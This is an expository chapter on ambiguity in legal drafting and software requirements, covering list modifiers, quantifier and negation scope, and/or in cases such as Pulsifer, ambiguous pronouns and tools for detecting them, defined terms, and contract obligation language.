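One argument for canons is that they let people predict how a court will read a sentence, so a drafter could safely leave a modifier at the end of a list. This works only if the form of the sentence shows which canon applies, courts apply that canon consistently, and writers and readers either know the canon or arrive at the same reading without it.

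The form of a sentence often doesn't show which canon applies. In *Lockhart*, the justices disagreed about whether three short phrases were parallel. Two older decisions look even harder to tell apart by form, because both concern lists that end with "any other" and a modifier, yet the Supreme Court read them in opposite ways. In 1959 it interpreted a law about fur invoices that listed a purchaser, an agent and several others, "or any other person who is engaged in dealing commercially" in furs. It applied the last phrase only to the "other person", as Scalia noted with approval in *Barnhart*. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the law listed a crime victim's losses, such as medical costs and lost income, and ended with "any other losses suffered by the victim as a proximate result of the offense". The Court applied the final phrase to every loss in the list, as Kagan pointed out.

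Courts are not consistent enough for a drafter to rely on. *Lockhart* and *Duguid* can be reconciled, since the statute in *Duguid* had a comma and a shared object, and context supported each result. But a drafter would then have to predict which context a court will find important, and the canon adds little to that prediction. Kimble (2015), in *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart*, quotes another scholar who calls the last-antecedent doctrine "so flexible that calling it a rule at all may be oxymoronic". Kenneth Adams, who writes about contract drafting, describes in *Many Judges Are Bad at Textual Interpretation* an appeals court that treated the two canons as "competing grammar rules" for a single statute.

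Canons may still help a judge who must choose a reading and wants to check a first impression. They help a drafter less, because a judge chooses between the canons only after a dispute has begun.

### How ordinary readers take such lists

Kagan defended the series-qualifier canon as "the completely ordinary way that people speak and listen, write and read". Alito replied that a canon's strength is an empirical question. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, studied that question for a range of canons, including these two. They recruited 4,500 people in the United States and a separate sample of law students. Participants did not need to know any canon to judge the invented scenarios, each of which met the conditions under which a court would apply one. The researchers concluded that many of the canons reflect an "intuitive anti-literalism", meaning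 that people interpret a rule by more than its literal words. This fits Alito's view that readers go by the sense of a sentence.

The parking sign "Only cars and trucks with permits are allowed" could require permits for both cars and trucks, or only for trucks. Randall and Solan, who use this example, report that in several earlier reading experiments people took a phrase in this position to cover both nouns. One explanation is that readers process joined items more easily when they match, and this wide reading keeps "cars" and "trucks" as two single words. American courts, however, have chosen the narrow reading more often. If judges want the meaning that most people would find, the last-antecedent rule, which favors the narrow reading, is a poor starting point for simple lists.

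The preference for the wide reading is also only a default, which content can change. Randall and Solan expected "cars and trucks without trailers" to produce more narrow readings, since trailers usually go with trucks. They did not expect the same from "trucks and cars without trailers", because "without trailers" would have to skip over "cars" to modify only "trucks", which English grammar does not allow. Reordering a list can therefore change which readings are available. Content might also lead a programmer to read "drafts, logs and backups stored off site" narrowly, because people often store backups off site, but to give "older than 90 days" the wide reading.

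Some readers may never decide which words a modifier covers. Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008) timed people reading sentences with a clause that could attach to either of two places. Under some conditions, people read these sentences faster than sentences with only one possible attachment. Swets and colleagues consider whether readers save time by leaving the attachment open. If so, a reviewer who reads a requirement quickly and easily may not have settled what it means.

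### Repairs

Once the drafter knows which reading the client wants, they can rewrite the sentence to avoid relying on the canons. The table compares some ways to rewrite the original 12-word requirement about deleting files.

| Intended reading | Rewritten requirement | Words | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | The program shall delete drafts older than 90 days, logs older than 90 days and backups older than 90 days. | 20 | None |
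| Wide | Of the files older than 90 days, the program shall delete drafts, logs and backups. | 15 | None, if all three are "files" |
| Wide | The program shall delete the following if older than 90 days: (a) drafts; (b) logs; and (c) backups. | 15 | None |
| Narrow | The program shall delete drafts of any age, logs of any age and backups older than 90 days. | 18 | None |
| Narrow | The program shall delete: (a) backups older than 90 days; (b) drafts; and (c) logs. | 12 | Very little |

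Repeating the modifier for each item is the most reliable repair but usually the longest. Repeating a modifier of m words across a list of n items adds m × (n − 1) words, which here is 4 × 2 = 8. Someone who later changes 90 days to 60 may also miss one of the copies.

Moving the modifier to the front takes less work, but it has to go in front of the whole statement. An adjective placed directly before the list, as in "expired drafts, logs and backups", could still describe only the drafts. Courts usually apply such an adjective to the whole list, though a programmer may not know this. Goldfarb finds Scalia and Garner's version of that rule generally consistent with earlier cases.

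Putting a comma before the modifier adds no words, but it is weak evidence of which items the modifier covers. *Duguid* supports reading a modifier after a comma as covering the whole list. Leaving the comma out does not reliably signal the narrow reading, since Kagan's everyday examples have no comma before the modifier and it still covers the whole list.

Lettered items work well when the modifier is in the words that introduce the list, but they are less safe when it is inside the last item. The list of losses in *Paroline* was lettered, and the Court still applied the phrase in the last item to all the others. The final row of the table therefore puts the backups first, since neither canon would apply their age limit to the drafts and logs that follow.

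Repeating a word such as "of" may not preserve the narrow reading. Randall and Solan discuss a California law of the 1970s that allowed a school to dismiss a teacher for "conviction of a felony or of any crime involving moral turpitude". A school board tried to dismiss Theodor Judge over his felony conviction for growing a marijuana plant at home. The second "of" separates the felony from the other crimes, and it makes sense for a school to treat every felony as serious. The courts nevertheless applied "involving moral turpitude" to both, found that growing the plant did not qualify, and let Judge keep his job.

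## The scope of all, any, only, not, and, or

Words such as "all", "not" and "only" apply to part of a sentence, and linguists call that part the word's scope. When a sentence contains two of these words, either may fall within the other's scope, and the meaning can change depending on which does.

### All, every and a

An example from Berry and colleagues is "All linguists prefer a theory". If "a" governs "all", there is one theory that every linguist prefers. If "all" governs "a", each linguist prefers some theory, and the theories may differ. In logical notation, ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". With t for theories and l for linguists, the two readings are:

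- One theory for everybody: ∃t ∀l Prefers(l, t)
- At least one theory each: ∀l ∃t Prefers(l, t)

Suppose there are only two linguists, Ana and Ben, and they prefer different theories. The second formula is then true and the first is false. The reverse can't happen, because if everybody prefers the same theory, then each person prefers a theory. The linguist Chris Barker notes that one scope reading often entails another in this way. To find out which reading the writer meant, a reviewer therefore has to ask about a case in which the linguists prefer different theories.

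"Every light has their switch" leaves open how many switches there are. "Every light" is singular and "their" is plural, so a room with six lights could have one shared switch or six separate ones. "Each light has a switch" does not quite fix this, because an electrician could connect all six lights to one switch and still comply. "Each light has its own switch" requires six, and "All lights share one switch" requires one.

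Berry and colleagues advise writers to use "each" for a property of every member of a group and "all" for a property of the whole group. One of them had two identical envelopes to post, and the clerk said, "Both cost $1.50." He took this as the total and handed over two dollars, but the clerk meant $1.50 for each envelope and wanted three dollars.

The second of two such words can govern the first. Notes on quantifiers from the University of Notre Dame give the example "There was a name tag near every plate", where "every" governs "a" because each plate has its own tag.

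### Not

Saarland University's *What Are Scope Ambiguities?* gives the example "Every student did not pass the exam", which can mean that no student passed or that at least one did not. If 29 of 30 students passed, the first reading is false and the second is true.

LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities* quotes the sentence "All external storage devices are not being detected as drives", which in context meant that the computer detected none of them. Without the context, it could also mean that the computer detected some but not all of them, so a technician would not know whether to suspect the computer or a single faulty device.

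A sentence that combines "not" with "because" can also be ambiguous. Berry and colleagues imagine a witness who says that a case "was not brought before committee because of the incident" the night before. This could mean that the incident kept the case from the committee, or that the case went to the committee for some other reason. Putting the reason first, as in "Because of the incident, the case was not brought before committee", leaves only the first reading.

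### Only

The traditional rule is to put "only" directly before the words it limits. Most English speakers put it before the verb instead, whatever it limits. This usually causes no confusion, but "I only nap after lunch" can plausibly mean either that the speaker naps at no other time of day or that the speaker does nothing else after lunch.

Berry and colleagues cite an essay by Peter Neumann that moves "only" through a sentence about secret users and secret data to produce 15 versions. Three of them, shortened here, would make very different security requirements:

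- "Only secret users may write secret data" stops everybody else from writing secret data.
- "Secret users may write only secret data" stops secret users from writing public data.
- "Secret users may only write secret data" strictly means that they may do nothing else with secret data, such as read it. Most people would probably take it as a ban on writing public data.

Berry and colleagues observe that two people understand each other if they both know the rule for placing "only" or both ignore it, but misunderstandings arise when just one of them knows it. A writer who follows the rule can therefore still be misread when "only" belongs before the verb. "Secret users may write secret data but may not read it" is safer because it doesn't rely on the rule.

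### And with or: the aircraft requirement

Another requirement from Alan Davis, which Berry and colleagues use to compare repairs, combines "and" with "or". It calls for an alert on aircraft that are non-friendly (N) and have an unknown mission (U) or the potential to enter restricted airspace within five minutes (P). The condition could mean either "(N and U) or P" or "N and (U or P)".

| Non-friendly (N) | Unknown mission (U) | May enter within 5 minutes (P) | (N and U) or P | N and (U or P) |
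|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| Yes | Yes | No | Alert | Alert |
| Yes | No | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| Yes | No | No | No alert | No alert |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Alert** | **No alert** |
| No | Yes | No | No alert | No alert |
| No | No | Yes | **Alert** | **No alert** |
| No | No | No | No alert | No alert |

The readings differ in two rows, both of which describe a friendly aircraft that may be about to enter restricted airspace. The grammar favors N and (U or P), because the single verb "have" covers both the mission and the potential. A programmer may still choose the other reading, because in logic and most programming languages "and" binds more tightly than "or", as multiplication comes before addition.

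Brackets around "has an unknown mission or the potential to enter" make the grouping explicit, but Berry and colleagues note that ordinary prose style discourages using them this way. The writer can also repeat "that is non-friendly and has" right after "or". The condition then becomes (N and U) or (N and P), which is equivalent to N and (U or P). This version is longer, but the second "that is non-friendly" shows where the alternative begins.

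A project can instead adopt a written convention that "and" binds before "or" throughout the document. The original sentence would then mean (N and U) or P, so a writer who wanted the other reading would still have to rewrite it. The convention also fails if a reader doesn't know about it.

Test cases help if they cover situations where the readings differ. Berry and colleagues propose two tests, one in which a friendly aircraft raises no alarm and one in which a non-friendly aircraft entering within five minutes does. The second test can't separate the readings because the aircraft raises an alarm on both. The first separates them only if the friendly aircraft is close to restricted airspace, which the test doesn't specify. A test stating that a friendly aircraft three minutes from restricted airspace raises no alarm would settle the question.

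The handbook also suggests adding a comment that a non-friendly aircraft is acceptable if it has a known mission or is more than five minutes away. This comment is wrong on both readings. It would accept a non-friendly aircraft with a known mission that is two minutes away, but in the table that aircraft raises an alert in both columns. The comment should use "and" instead of "or", because the opposite of "U or P" is "neither U nor P".

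### "And" after "does not have" in Pulsifer

The Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) turned on the same interaction between "and" and a negation. Federal law sets minimum prison sentences for some drug crimes, but a "safety valve" exempts defendants who meet five criteria. Under the first, as Congress rewrote it in 2018, the defendant must be someone who "does not have":

- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out points from 1-point offenses;
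- (B) a prior 3-point offense; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offense.

Under federal sentencing guidelines, an earlier prison sentence generally counts for three points if it was longer than 13 months and two if it was between 60 days and 13 months.

Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least 15 years. Two earlier 3-point offenses gave him six points, so he had A and B but not C. The appeals court, as NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, reports, distinguished a "joint" from a "distributive" reading of "and":

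- Joint: not (A and B and C). Only a defendant with all three is disqualified, so Pulsifer could be eligible.
- Distributive: (not A) and (not B) and (not C). Any one of the three disqualifies a defendant, so Pulsifer was not eligible.

Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, chose the distributive reading but accepted that the grammar allowed both. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, while a hospital that tells patients not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before an operation forbids each of the three. People tell these apart because they know that drinking and driving are usually dangerous only together, but that eating can harm a surgical patient who doesn't also drink or smoke.

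Kagan therefore looked at what A, B and C contained. A defendant with a 3-point offense and a 2-point offense has five points, which is over the four-point limit in A. On the joint reading, anyone who had B and C would also have A, so Congress would have had no reason to include A. The joint reading would also treat some worse offenders better. Someone with five violent 3-point offenses could qualify because none of them was a 2-point offense, while someone with one 3-point offense and one violent 2-point offense could not.

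Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the joint reading was the ordinary one, as the government had conceded in the lower courts. Three of the other criteria use "or" where a single trait is enough to disqualify a defendant. Gorsuch also pointed out that the law refers to a single defendant. The singular matters because "a charitable and educational institution" has to be both, while "charitable and educational institutions" may be two kinds of institution. In a survey cited to the Court, more ordinary readers chose the joint reading of a sentence with the same structure than any other reading.

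Gorsuch denied that this reading made A useless. A defendant's 3-point offense can be so old that the guidelines no longer count its points, so the defendant could have B and C without having more than four points. Kagan replied that a conviction that adds no points is not a 3-point offense. The redundancy argument therefore depends on the meaning of "3-point offense", which is also disputed. Kagan's comparison of worse and lesser offenders doesn't depend on that phrase. Gorsuch answered that the distributive reading also has odd results, since one extra day in prison can turn a 2-point offense into a disqualifying 3-point one.

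Pulsifer's last argument relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The majority held that the context left only one plausible reading, so the rule did not apply. But seven appeals courts had already split four to three over the provision, which is good evidence that competent readers could read it either way.

According to U.S. Sentencing Commission figures that Gorsuch cited, about 33% of drug offenders were eligible for the safety valve under the old law. The joint reading would have raised that share to about 66%, and the distributive reading raised it to about 44%.

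The justices also disagreed about whether "or" would have prevented the dispute. Kagan imagined a chef who buys broccoli if a supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower", which probably means only when all three are missing. But if the chef places an order whenever the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread", running out of any one of them is enough. Gorsuch replied that "or" was clear everywhere else in this law. A drafter can avoid the question by writing "has none of the following" for the distributive reading, or "has at most two of the following three" for the joint one.

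### And and or in contracts

Adams and Kaye argue in *Revisiting the Ambiguity of "And" and "Or" in Legal Drafting* (2006) that the number of readings depends on the kind of sentence as well as the conjunction. The table adapts three of their examples.

| Sentence | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| Acme shall notify Able and Baker. | Acme must notify each of them; or it must notify them as a group. |
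| Acme may notify Able and Baker. | Acme may notify both but not just one; or it may notify either or both; or it may notify them as a group. |
| Acme shall not notify Able and Baker. | Acme must notify neither; or it may notify one but not both; or it must not notify them as a group. |

They consider "neither" the more natural reading of the prohibition. In *Pulsifer*, Kagan used the same example, from Adams's manual on contract drafting, to support the distributive reading.

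Guides to legal drafting often warn that "or" may be inclusive ("A or B or both") or exclusive ("A or B but not both"). Adams and Kaye think this warning is exaggerated. They argue that if a law provides for "a $500 fine or ten days in jail", a judge may not impose both. In contrast, the prohibition "Acme shall not dissolve Subsidiary A or Subsidiary B" most naturally protects both subsidiaries.

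Their main example is *SouthTrust Bank v. Copeland One*, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in 2003. A bank had a lease for a cash machine at a mall, which gave the bank the exclusive right to operate "an ATM or any other type of banking facility" there. When the landlord leased the bank's former branch premises to a competitor, the bank claimed that it alone could run a branch at the mall. The court found "or" ambiguous and read it against the bank, which had drafted the lease.

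Adams and Kaye agree with the result but argue that the lease was unambiguous and gave the bank an exclusive right to one kind of facility or the other, but not both. They concede that the bank probably did not intend this, because it would have had to remove the ATM before opening a branch, which makes it harder to accept that no other reading was reasonable. Their suggested wording, "an ATM and, at its discretion, any other type of banking facility", would have avoided the dispute.

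### When knowledge of the world is enough

Most readers never notice these ambiguities, so one can object that logical notation raises doubts nobody had. LibreTexts explains that people don't find the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" ambiguous partly because only one reading fits what they know about the world.

Berry and colleagues raise an unnecessary doubt about a hotel sign that read "Any electrical appliance is not allowed in the pool area." They argue that "any" here means "some", so the sign bans only at least one appliance, a condition already met by the millions of appliances in people's homes. This reading is strained, and guests are unlikely to bring a hairdryer to the pool because of it. "No electrical appliance is allowed" is better English, but the original sign was probably safe enough.

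Adams and Kaye likewise accept that some ambiguities are not worth removing. A seller who states that it has complied with "all laws applicable to the Business and the Acquired Assets" could in theory mean only the laws that apply to both. They think a drafter may reasonably keep the phrase, since the natural reading is clear and the precise version is longer.

The objection fails when the reader lacks the relevant knowledge. "All persons have a unique national insurance number" seems clear because people know that each person has a different number. When Berry and colleagues replace the last three words with "qwertyuiop", the reader can no longer tell whether everybody shares one. For a programmer new to a field, many technical terms are no more informative than "qwertyuiop". "All pumps have a unique fallback controller" could mean that the pumps share one controller or that each has its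 own.

Readers may also rely on different background knowledge. Berry and colleagues describe a restaurant menu that offered "a vegetable and salad or soup" with each main course. The customer guessed that the choice was between salad and soup, because North Americans eat both before the main course, and the waitress confirmed it. Berry and colleagues point out that this reasoning would not work in China, where soup comes after the main course.

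General knowledge doesn't help when both readings are sensible. An air force might want an alert when one of its own planes is about to stray into restricted airspace, or it might find such alerts a nuisance. A programmer who thinks one reading is obvious may not have thought of the other, and would have to ask the air force which it wants.

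## Pronouns, names and defined terms

Referential ambiguity arises when a pronoun, name or description could refer to more than one thing. An example from Berry and colleagues is "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", where "they" could mean the trucks or the roads. A driver who sets out early usually satisfies both readings. But if the roads freeze at six in the evening and the trucks at midnight, a driver who starts at ten complies only if "they" means the trucks. Repeating the noun, as in "before the roads freeze", removes the ambiguity.

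### Words that point back and words that point outward

Linguists call a word like "they" an anaphor. It takes its reference from an earlier expression, the antecedent. Phrases such as "if not" can also be anaphors. A specification for a cash machine might say, "If the machine accepts the card, the user enters the PIN. If not, the card is rejected." Here "if not" probably means "if the machine does not accept the card", but it could mean "if the user does not enter the PIN". On the first reading, the specification doesn't cover a user whose card is accepted but who never enters the PIN.

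Deictic expressions, such as "now", "here" and "the current version", point to the situation instead of the text. Berry and colleagues compare them to pointers in the programming language C, which hold the location of a piece of data. An anaphor is like a pointer to a pointer, because the reader must find the antecedent and then the thing the antecedent refers to.

The possible referents of an unclear anaphor appear in the text, but the possible versions meant by "The installer shall back up the current version" do not. If the program was at version 4 when the author wrote the requirement and is at version 6 when the installer runs, "current" could mean either. Replacing "the current version" with "the version installed when the backup starts" removes this ambiguity.

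### Detecting ambiguous pronouns

Programs can easily find pronouns, but telling which ones are ambiguous is harder. *Automated Handling of Anaphoric Ambiguity in Requirements* (Ezzini, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of doing this. In one of its examples, a surveillance component sends approval requests to a database server. The next sentence says that if the request contains storage parameters, "it shall create a configuration record". Five noun phrases come before "it". Two are plural, and a request can't create a record, which leaves the component and the server. "It" refers to the component, but a reader would need to know the system to tell.

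The researchers collected 22 industrial specifications from eight fields, including medicine, railways and defence. Two annotators with expertise in linguistics marked what each of 737 pronouns referred to, or marked it as unclear. A pronoun counted as ambiguous if either annotator was unsure or if they chose different antecedents. By this standard, 342 pronouns (46%) were ambiguous.

Ezzini, Arora and colleagues (2022) report in *TAPHSIR*, a paper on the resulting tool, that for about 87% of those, both annotators thought the pronoun was clear but understood it differently. This unconscious disambiguation suggests that reviewers asked to report unclear pronouns would miss most of them. The figure may be too high for a real project team, since the annotators were outsiders and a careless slip by either one also counted as a disagreement.

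Three of the six methods use classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples. Each classifier pairs the pronoun with each possible antecedent and labels each pair correct, incorrect or inconclusive. One uses 45 language features, such as whether the pronoun and antecedent are both singular. Another uses numerical representations of the text from BERT, an early language model, and the third uses both. The rules for turning these labels into a verdict draw on *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011), which studied pronouns that different readers interpret differently.

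Two more methods use SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, to pick the antecedent directly. They treat a pronoun as clear if exactly one candidate has a probability of at least 90%. The last method runs two standard programs for interpreting pronouns and flags any pronoun they disagree on.

The researchers tested the methods on part of the industrial data and on ReqEval, an existing set of 109 pronouns, 62 of them ambiguous. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the makeup of the two full datasets.

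| Method | Industrial data: precision | Industrial data: recall | ReqEval: precision | ReqEval: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined classifier | 58.2% | 100% | 61.5% | 100% |
| Classifier with language features | 57.6% | 100% | 61.8% | 98.9% |
| Classifier with BERT | 57.5% | 100% | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| SpanBERT trained on general text | 40.0% | 81.8% | 60.2% | 75.8% |
| SpanBERT also trained on requirements | 36.9% | 77.2% | 57.6% | 96.8% |
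| Two standard programs | 52.4% | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Flagging every pronoun | about 46% | 100% | 56.9% | 100% |

The combined classifier's perfect recall is less impressive compared with the baseline. On ReqEval, its precision was 61.5%, which means it flagged about 101 of the 109 pronouns and spared a reviewer only about eight. It did better on the industrial data, where it flagged about 80 of every 100 pronouns, assuming the test portion had the same mix as the whole set. At that rate, a reviewer would still have to check roughly 380 of the 480 or so pronouns that Ezzini and colleagues expect in a specification with 2,000 requirements. In a new document, it may be simpler to repeat the noun wherever a pronoun would have two possible antecedents.

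SpanBERT was better at working out what the clear pronouns referred to. The version trained on requirements had an average success rate of about 98%, counting answers that partly overlapped with the right phrase as correct. This figure covers only pronouns on which the annotators agreed, so it doesn't show that SpanBERT can work out the meaning of an ambiguous one. Ezzini and colleagues suggest that when SpanBERT's answer differs from the engineer's interpretation, the difference can serve as a warning that a programmer might misread the pronoun too.

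More recent detectors score higher. Iltaf (2026) reports weighted F1 scores mostly between 0.88 and 0.95 for detecting four kinds of defect, including ambiguous pronouns. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall, but it also counts clear text that is correctly passed, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

### Language models and unclear pronouns

Larger language models can interpret pronouns without special training, but noticing that a pronoun is ambiguous is a separate skill. In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested both skills on 1,930 short sentences. In about half, the pronoun had a likely referent, as in "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", where "he" is probably Matthew. The rest had no likely referent, as in "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter".

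People identified 78% of the ambiguous sentences and gave the expected answer for 77% of the clear ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4o who the pronoun referred to, it answered correctly for 88% of the clear sentences but identified only 23% of the ambiguous ones. When they told it to answer "Ambiguous" where appropriate, it identified 83% of the ambiguous sentences, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell to 42%. Another prompt raised detection to 99.6% and lowered accuracy to 5%, which is close to labelling every sentence ambiguous. The reasoning model o3 showed the same trade-off.

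The "clear" sentences in this test only lean towards one answer. The human participants were confident of the expected answer just 51% of the time, so some of the models' uncertain answers were defensible. The models are also several generations old, and Shore and colleagues expected later ones to improve quickly if their training stopped rewarding confident guesses.

The wording of a request can also affect whether a model acknowledges an ambiguity. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave five models short conversations that mentioned, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asked, "Why can it fly?" An acceptable response covered both the helicopter and the owl, expressed uncertainty or asked which one the user meant. GPT-4o responded acceptably in 81% of the English conversations. When they added an instruction to use simple language, the models almost always gave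 a direct answer, and the best model averaged only 38% acceptable responses across five languages. Additional training on 1,388 pairs of better and worse responses substantially improved the smallest model, so training at least partly determines this behavior.

### Two ships named Peerless

A name can also refer to two things, and this may not be clear from its wording. The standard example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 case in the English Court of Exchequer. Raffles had agreed to sell 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. Raffles offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one.

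Raffles's lawyer argued that the ship did not matter, because the contract was for cotton and named a ship only so that the deal would end if that ship was lost. Chief Baron Pollock, one of the judges, answered that a buyer of goods in warehouse A does not have to accept similar goods from warehouse B. The buyers' lawyer then argued that the second ship revealed a latent ambiguity, so evidence from outside the contract could show that each side had meant a different ship. In that case, he said, they had never agreed. The judges stopped him there and decided for the buyers.

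The court gave no reasons. It ruled only that the buyers' account, if true, was a good defence, and nobody had yet proved what either side meant. Lawyers often cite the case for the principle that a contract requires a meeting of minds, but that was the buyers' argument.

No bale could fit both readings of "Peerless", because it could not arrive on both ships, whereas the two meanings of "chicken" in *Frigaliment* overlap. When Pollock mentioned the different sailing dates, Raffles's lawyer replied that the time of sailing was not part of the contract, though including it would have prevented the dispute.

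### How defined terms work and fail

Contract drafters try to prevent ambiguous references by defining terms. The drafter writes a definition, such as "'Software' means the program described in Schedule 1", and then uses "Software", capitalized, whenever the contract refers to that program. The capital letter is a cue to look up the definition. Consistent use matters because a reader who finds "Software" in one clause and "the application" in another may think they are different programs.

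A reviewer can test a defined term by replacing it with its definition wherever it occurs. If a sentence no longer makes sense or takes on an unintended meaning, the definition or the sentence is wrong. The following invented examples show seven common failures.

| Failure | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Defined but unused | The contract defines "Emergency Repair", but no clause mentions one. | The drafter may have deleted a clause by mistake. |
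| Used but undefined | "The Supplier shall announce Planned Downtime." | The reader looks for a definition that does not exist. |
| Circular | "'User' means a holder of a Licence." "'Licence' means the permission held by a User." | Neither definition says who qualifies. |
| Defined twice | "Business Day" includes Saturday in clause 1 but not in Schedule 2. | A notice sent on Saturday may or may not be on time. |
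| Hidden obligation | "'Backup' means a copy of the data, which the Supplier shall make nightly." | A reader looking for the supplier's duties may miss this one. |
| "Includes" instead of "means" | "'Confidential Information' includes source code and customer lists." | A price list may or may not be confidential. |
| Ordinary sense | "'Product' means the Supplier's software." "The Customer shall not develop a competing Product." | The customer's own software is not a "Product", so the ban may cover nothing. |

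A simple program can find the first four failures. It can compare the list of defined terms with the capitalised terms in the text and find any that appear in only one of the two. It can find circular definitions by drawing an arrow from each term to every other defined term in its definition and looking for a loop. The other three failures depend more on what the drafter meant. For example, a drafter may choose "includes" deliberately to leave room for items that nobody has thought of.

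Using a defined word in its ordinary sense is risky because courts usually apply the definition. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that protects whistleblowers from retaliation and defines a "whistleblower" as someone who reports a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Paul Somers had reported his concerns only to senior management before the company fired him. The Court held that he did not meet the definition, though many people would call him a whistleblower.

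### A definition with two readings

Definitions can be ambiguous too. In *Chartbrook v Persimmon Homes* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, interpreted a contract between a landowner, Chartbrook, and a developer, Persimmon. Besides a basic price for the land, Persimmon owed an "Additional Residential Payment". The definition set this at 23.4% of the price achieved for each flat "in excess of" a guaranteed minimum value, less certain costs. Grammatically, "in excess of" could attach to the price or to the 23.4%. With P for the price, M for the minimum and C for the costs, the two readings were:

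- Chartbrook: 23.4% × (P − M − C)
- Persimmon: 23.4% × (P − C) − M

Suppose a flat sells for £300,000, with a minimum of £50,000 and costs of £10,000. Persimmon owes £56,160 on the first reading and £17,860 on the second. For the whole development, the totals were about £4.48 million and £897,000 respectively.

The lower courts had accepted Chartbrook's reading, but the Lords unanimously chose Persimmon's because the alternative made little commercial sense. Lord Hoffmann also considered the ordinary meaning of the defined terms. "Minimum Guaranteed" suggested an amount that Chartbrook would receive in any case, and "Additional" suggested a top-up if the flats sold well. The decision shows that the choice of a defined term can affect how a court interprets an unclear definition, even when drafters treat the term as an arbitrary label.

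### What a definition can settle

A definition can make a term refer to the same thing throughout a contract without settling what that thing is. Suppose the cotton contract had defined "Ship" as "the Peerless, from Bombay" and had used "Ship" in every clause. All the clauses would then concern the same ship, but the parties could still disagree about which of the two ships it was.

The definition needs a detail that fits only one thing, such as a sailing date, a registration number or a street address, to settle that choice. The drafter may not know that a second ship exists, so including such details routinely is safer. A description can also fail because nothing fits it, and capitalising it as a defined term, such as "Chilled Water System", does not solve that problem. In the *Korte* case, the Army wanted to extend a base-wide water system that did not exist.

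Some definitions, such as "'Deposit' means £5,000", don't depend on identifying anything in the world, because the contract itself fixes the amount. But "'Software' means the current version of the program" carries the ambiguity of "current" into every clause that mentions the Software. The drafter does, however, have to correct the problem only once, in the definition.

### Requirements glossaries

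A glossary does a similar job in a software specification. It usually lists each technical term with its meaning, and often its abbreviations and synonyms. Contract drafters can define a word to mean almost anything, whereas a glossary more often gives the meaning people in the field already use.

Finding the terms in a long specification by hand is slow. An extraction program typically collects the noun phrases, discards those too common to need explaining, and offers the rest as candidates. *Automated Extraction and Clustering of Requirements Glossary Terms* (Arora, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2017) also sorts the candidates into clusters of related terms. In three industrial case studies, this method improved recall by 20% or more over general-purpose extraction tools, with similar or better precision. *Practical Guidelines for the Selection and Evaluation of Natural Language Processing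 Techniques* (2024) explains that clustering suits this task because nobody has to specify the groups in advance.

The clusters help with the common problem of using two terms for the same thing. If a bank's specification mentions both "the customer" and "the account holder", a programmer may create two records for the same person. An analyst who sees the terms together can ask whether they mean the same thing. The program can't determine this, because similar terms may need to stay separate. For example, a parent who opens an account for a child might be the customer but not the account holder.

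Two people may understand the same word differently, which clustering doesn't reveal. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) uses language models to find terms that analysts and experts in the field may interpret differently, and to write an open-ended question about each one. The best model tested, GPT-4o-mini, had an average recall of 0.75. The questions go to the experts, who can say what each term means in their field.

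## Shall, must, will and may: wording obligations

A contract can define all its terms and still leave people unsure who has to do what. An obligation has a single reading only if the wording specifies who owes it, what they have to do, by when, and what happens if they don't. A failure may give the other side a claim for damages, or it may stop something else, such as a payment, from becoming due.

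"The final report shall be delivered promptly" specifies only what must be done. "The Consultant shall deliver the final report by 1 June" adds who must do it and by when, but a client who receives the report on 3 June still can't tell whether the consultant's fee is due. The contract usually needs another sentence to settle that, such as "If the Consultant delivers the report after 1 June, the Client is not required to pay the fee."

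### Categories of contract language

Many contracts use "shall" for almost everything, from promises to definitions. In *Categories of Contract Language*, a chapter from the fifth edition of a manual for contract drafters, Kenneth Adams gives each category of sentence its own verb form and advises choosing the category before the verb. The table condenses the manual's reference chart.

| Category | What the sentence does | Verb form | Example |
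|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Introduces the terms | "agree" | The parties therefore agree as follows: |
| Performance | Does something through the act of signing | "hereby" and the present tense | Acme hereby purchases the Assets from Jackson. |
| Obligation on the subject | Gives a duty to the party that is the subject | "shall" | Acme shall purchase the Shares from Hughes. |
| Obligation on someone else | Requires something when the subject can't owe a duty | "must" | The Closing must take place at Acme's offices. |
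| Discretion | Leaves a party free to choose | "may" or "is not required to" | Schmidt may transfer the Shares to Lee. |
| Prohibition | Forbids the subject to do something | "shall not" | The Customer shall not modify the Equipment. |
| Policy | States a rule about the contract itself | Present tense, or "will" for an uncertain future event | New York law governs this agreement. |
| Condition | Makes one thing depend on another | "if", "it is a condition", or "to ..., Acme must ..." | If Jones ceases to be employed by the Company, the Option will terminate. |
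| Declaration | Asserts or accepts a fact | "states" or "acknowledges" | Acme states that the Equipment is listed on schedule A. |
| Intention | Records a status that later events may change | "intend that ... will" | The parties intend that the Consultant will be an independent contractor. |
| Recommendation | Gives advice without requiring anything | "recommends" | The Company recommends that the Participant consult a legal adviser. |

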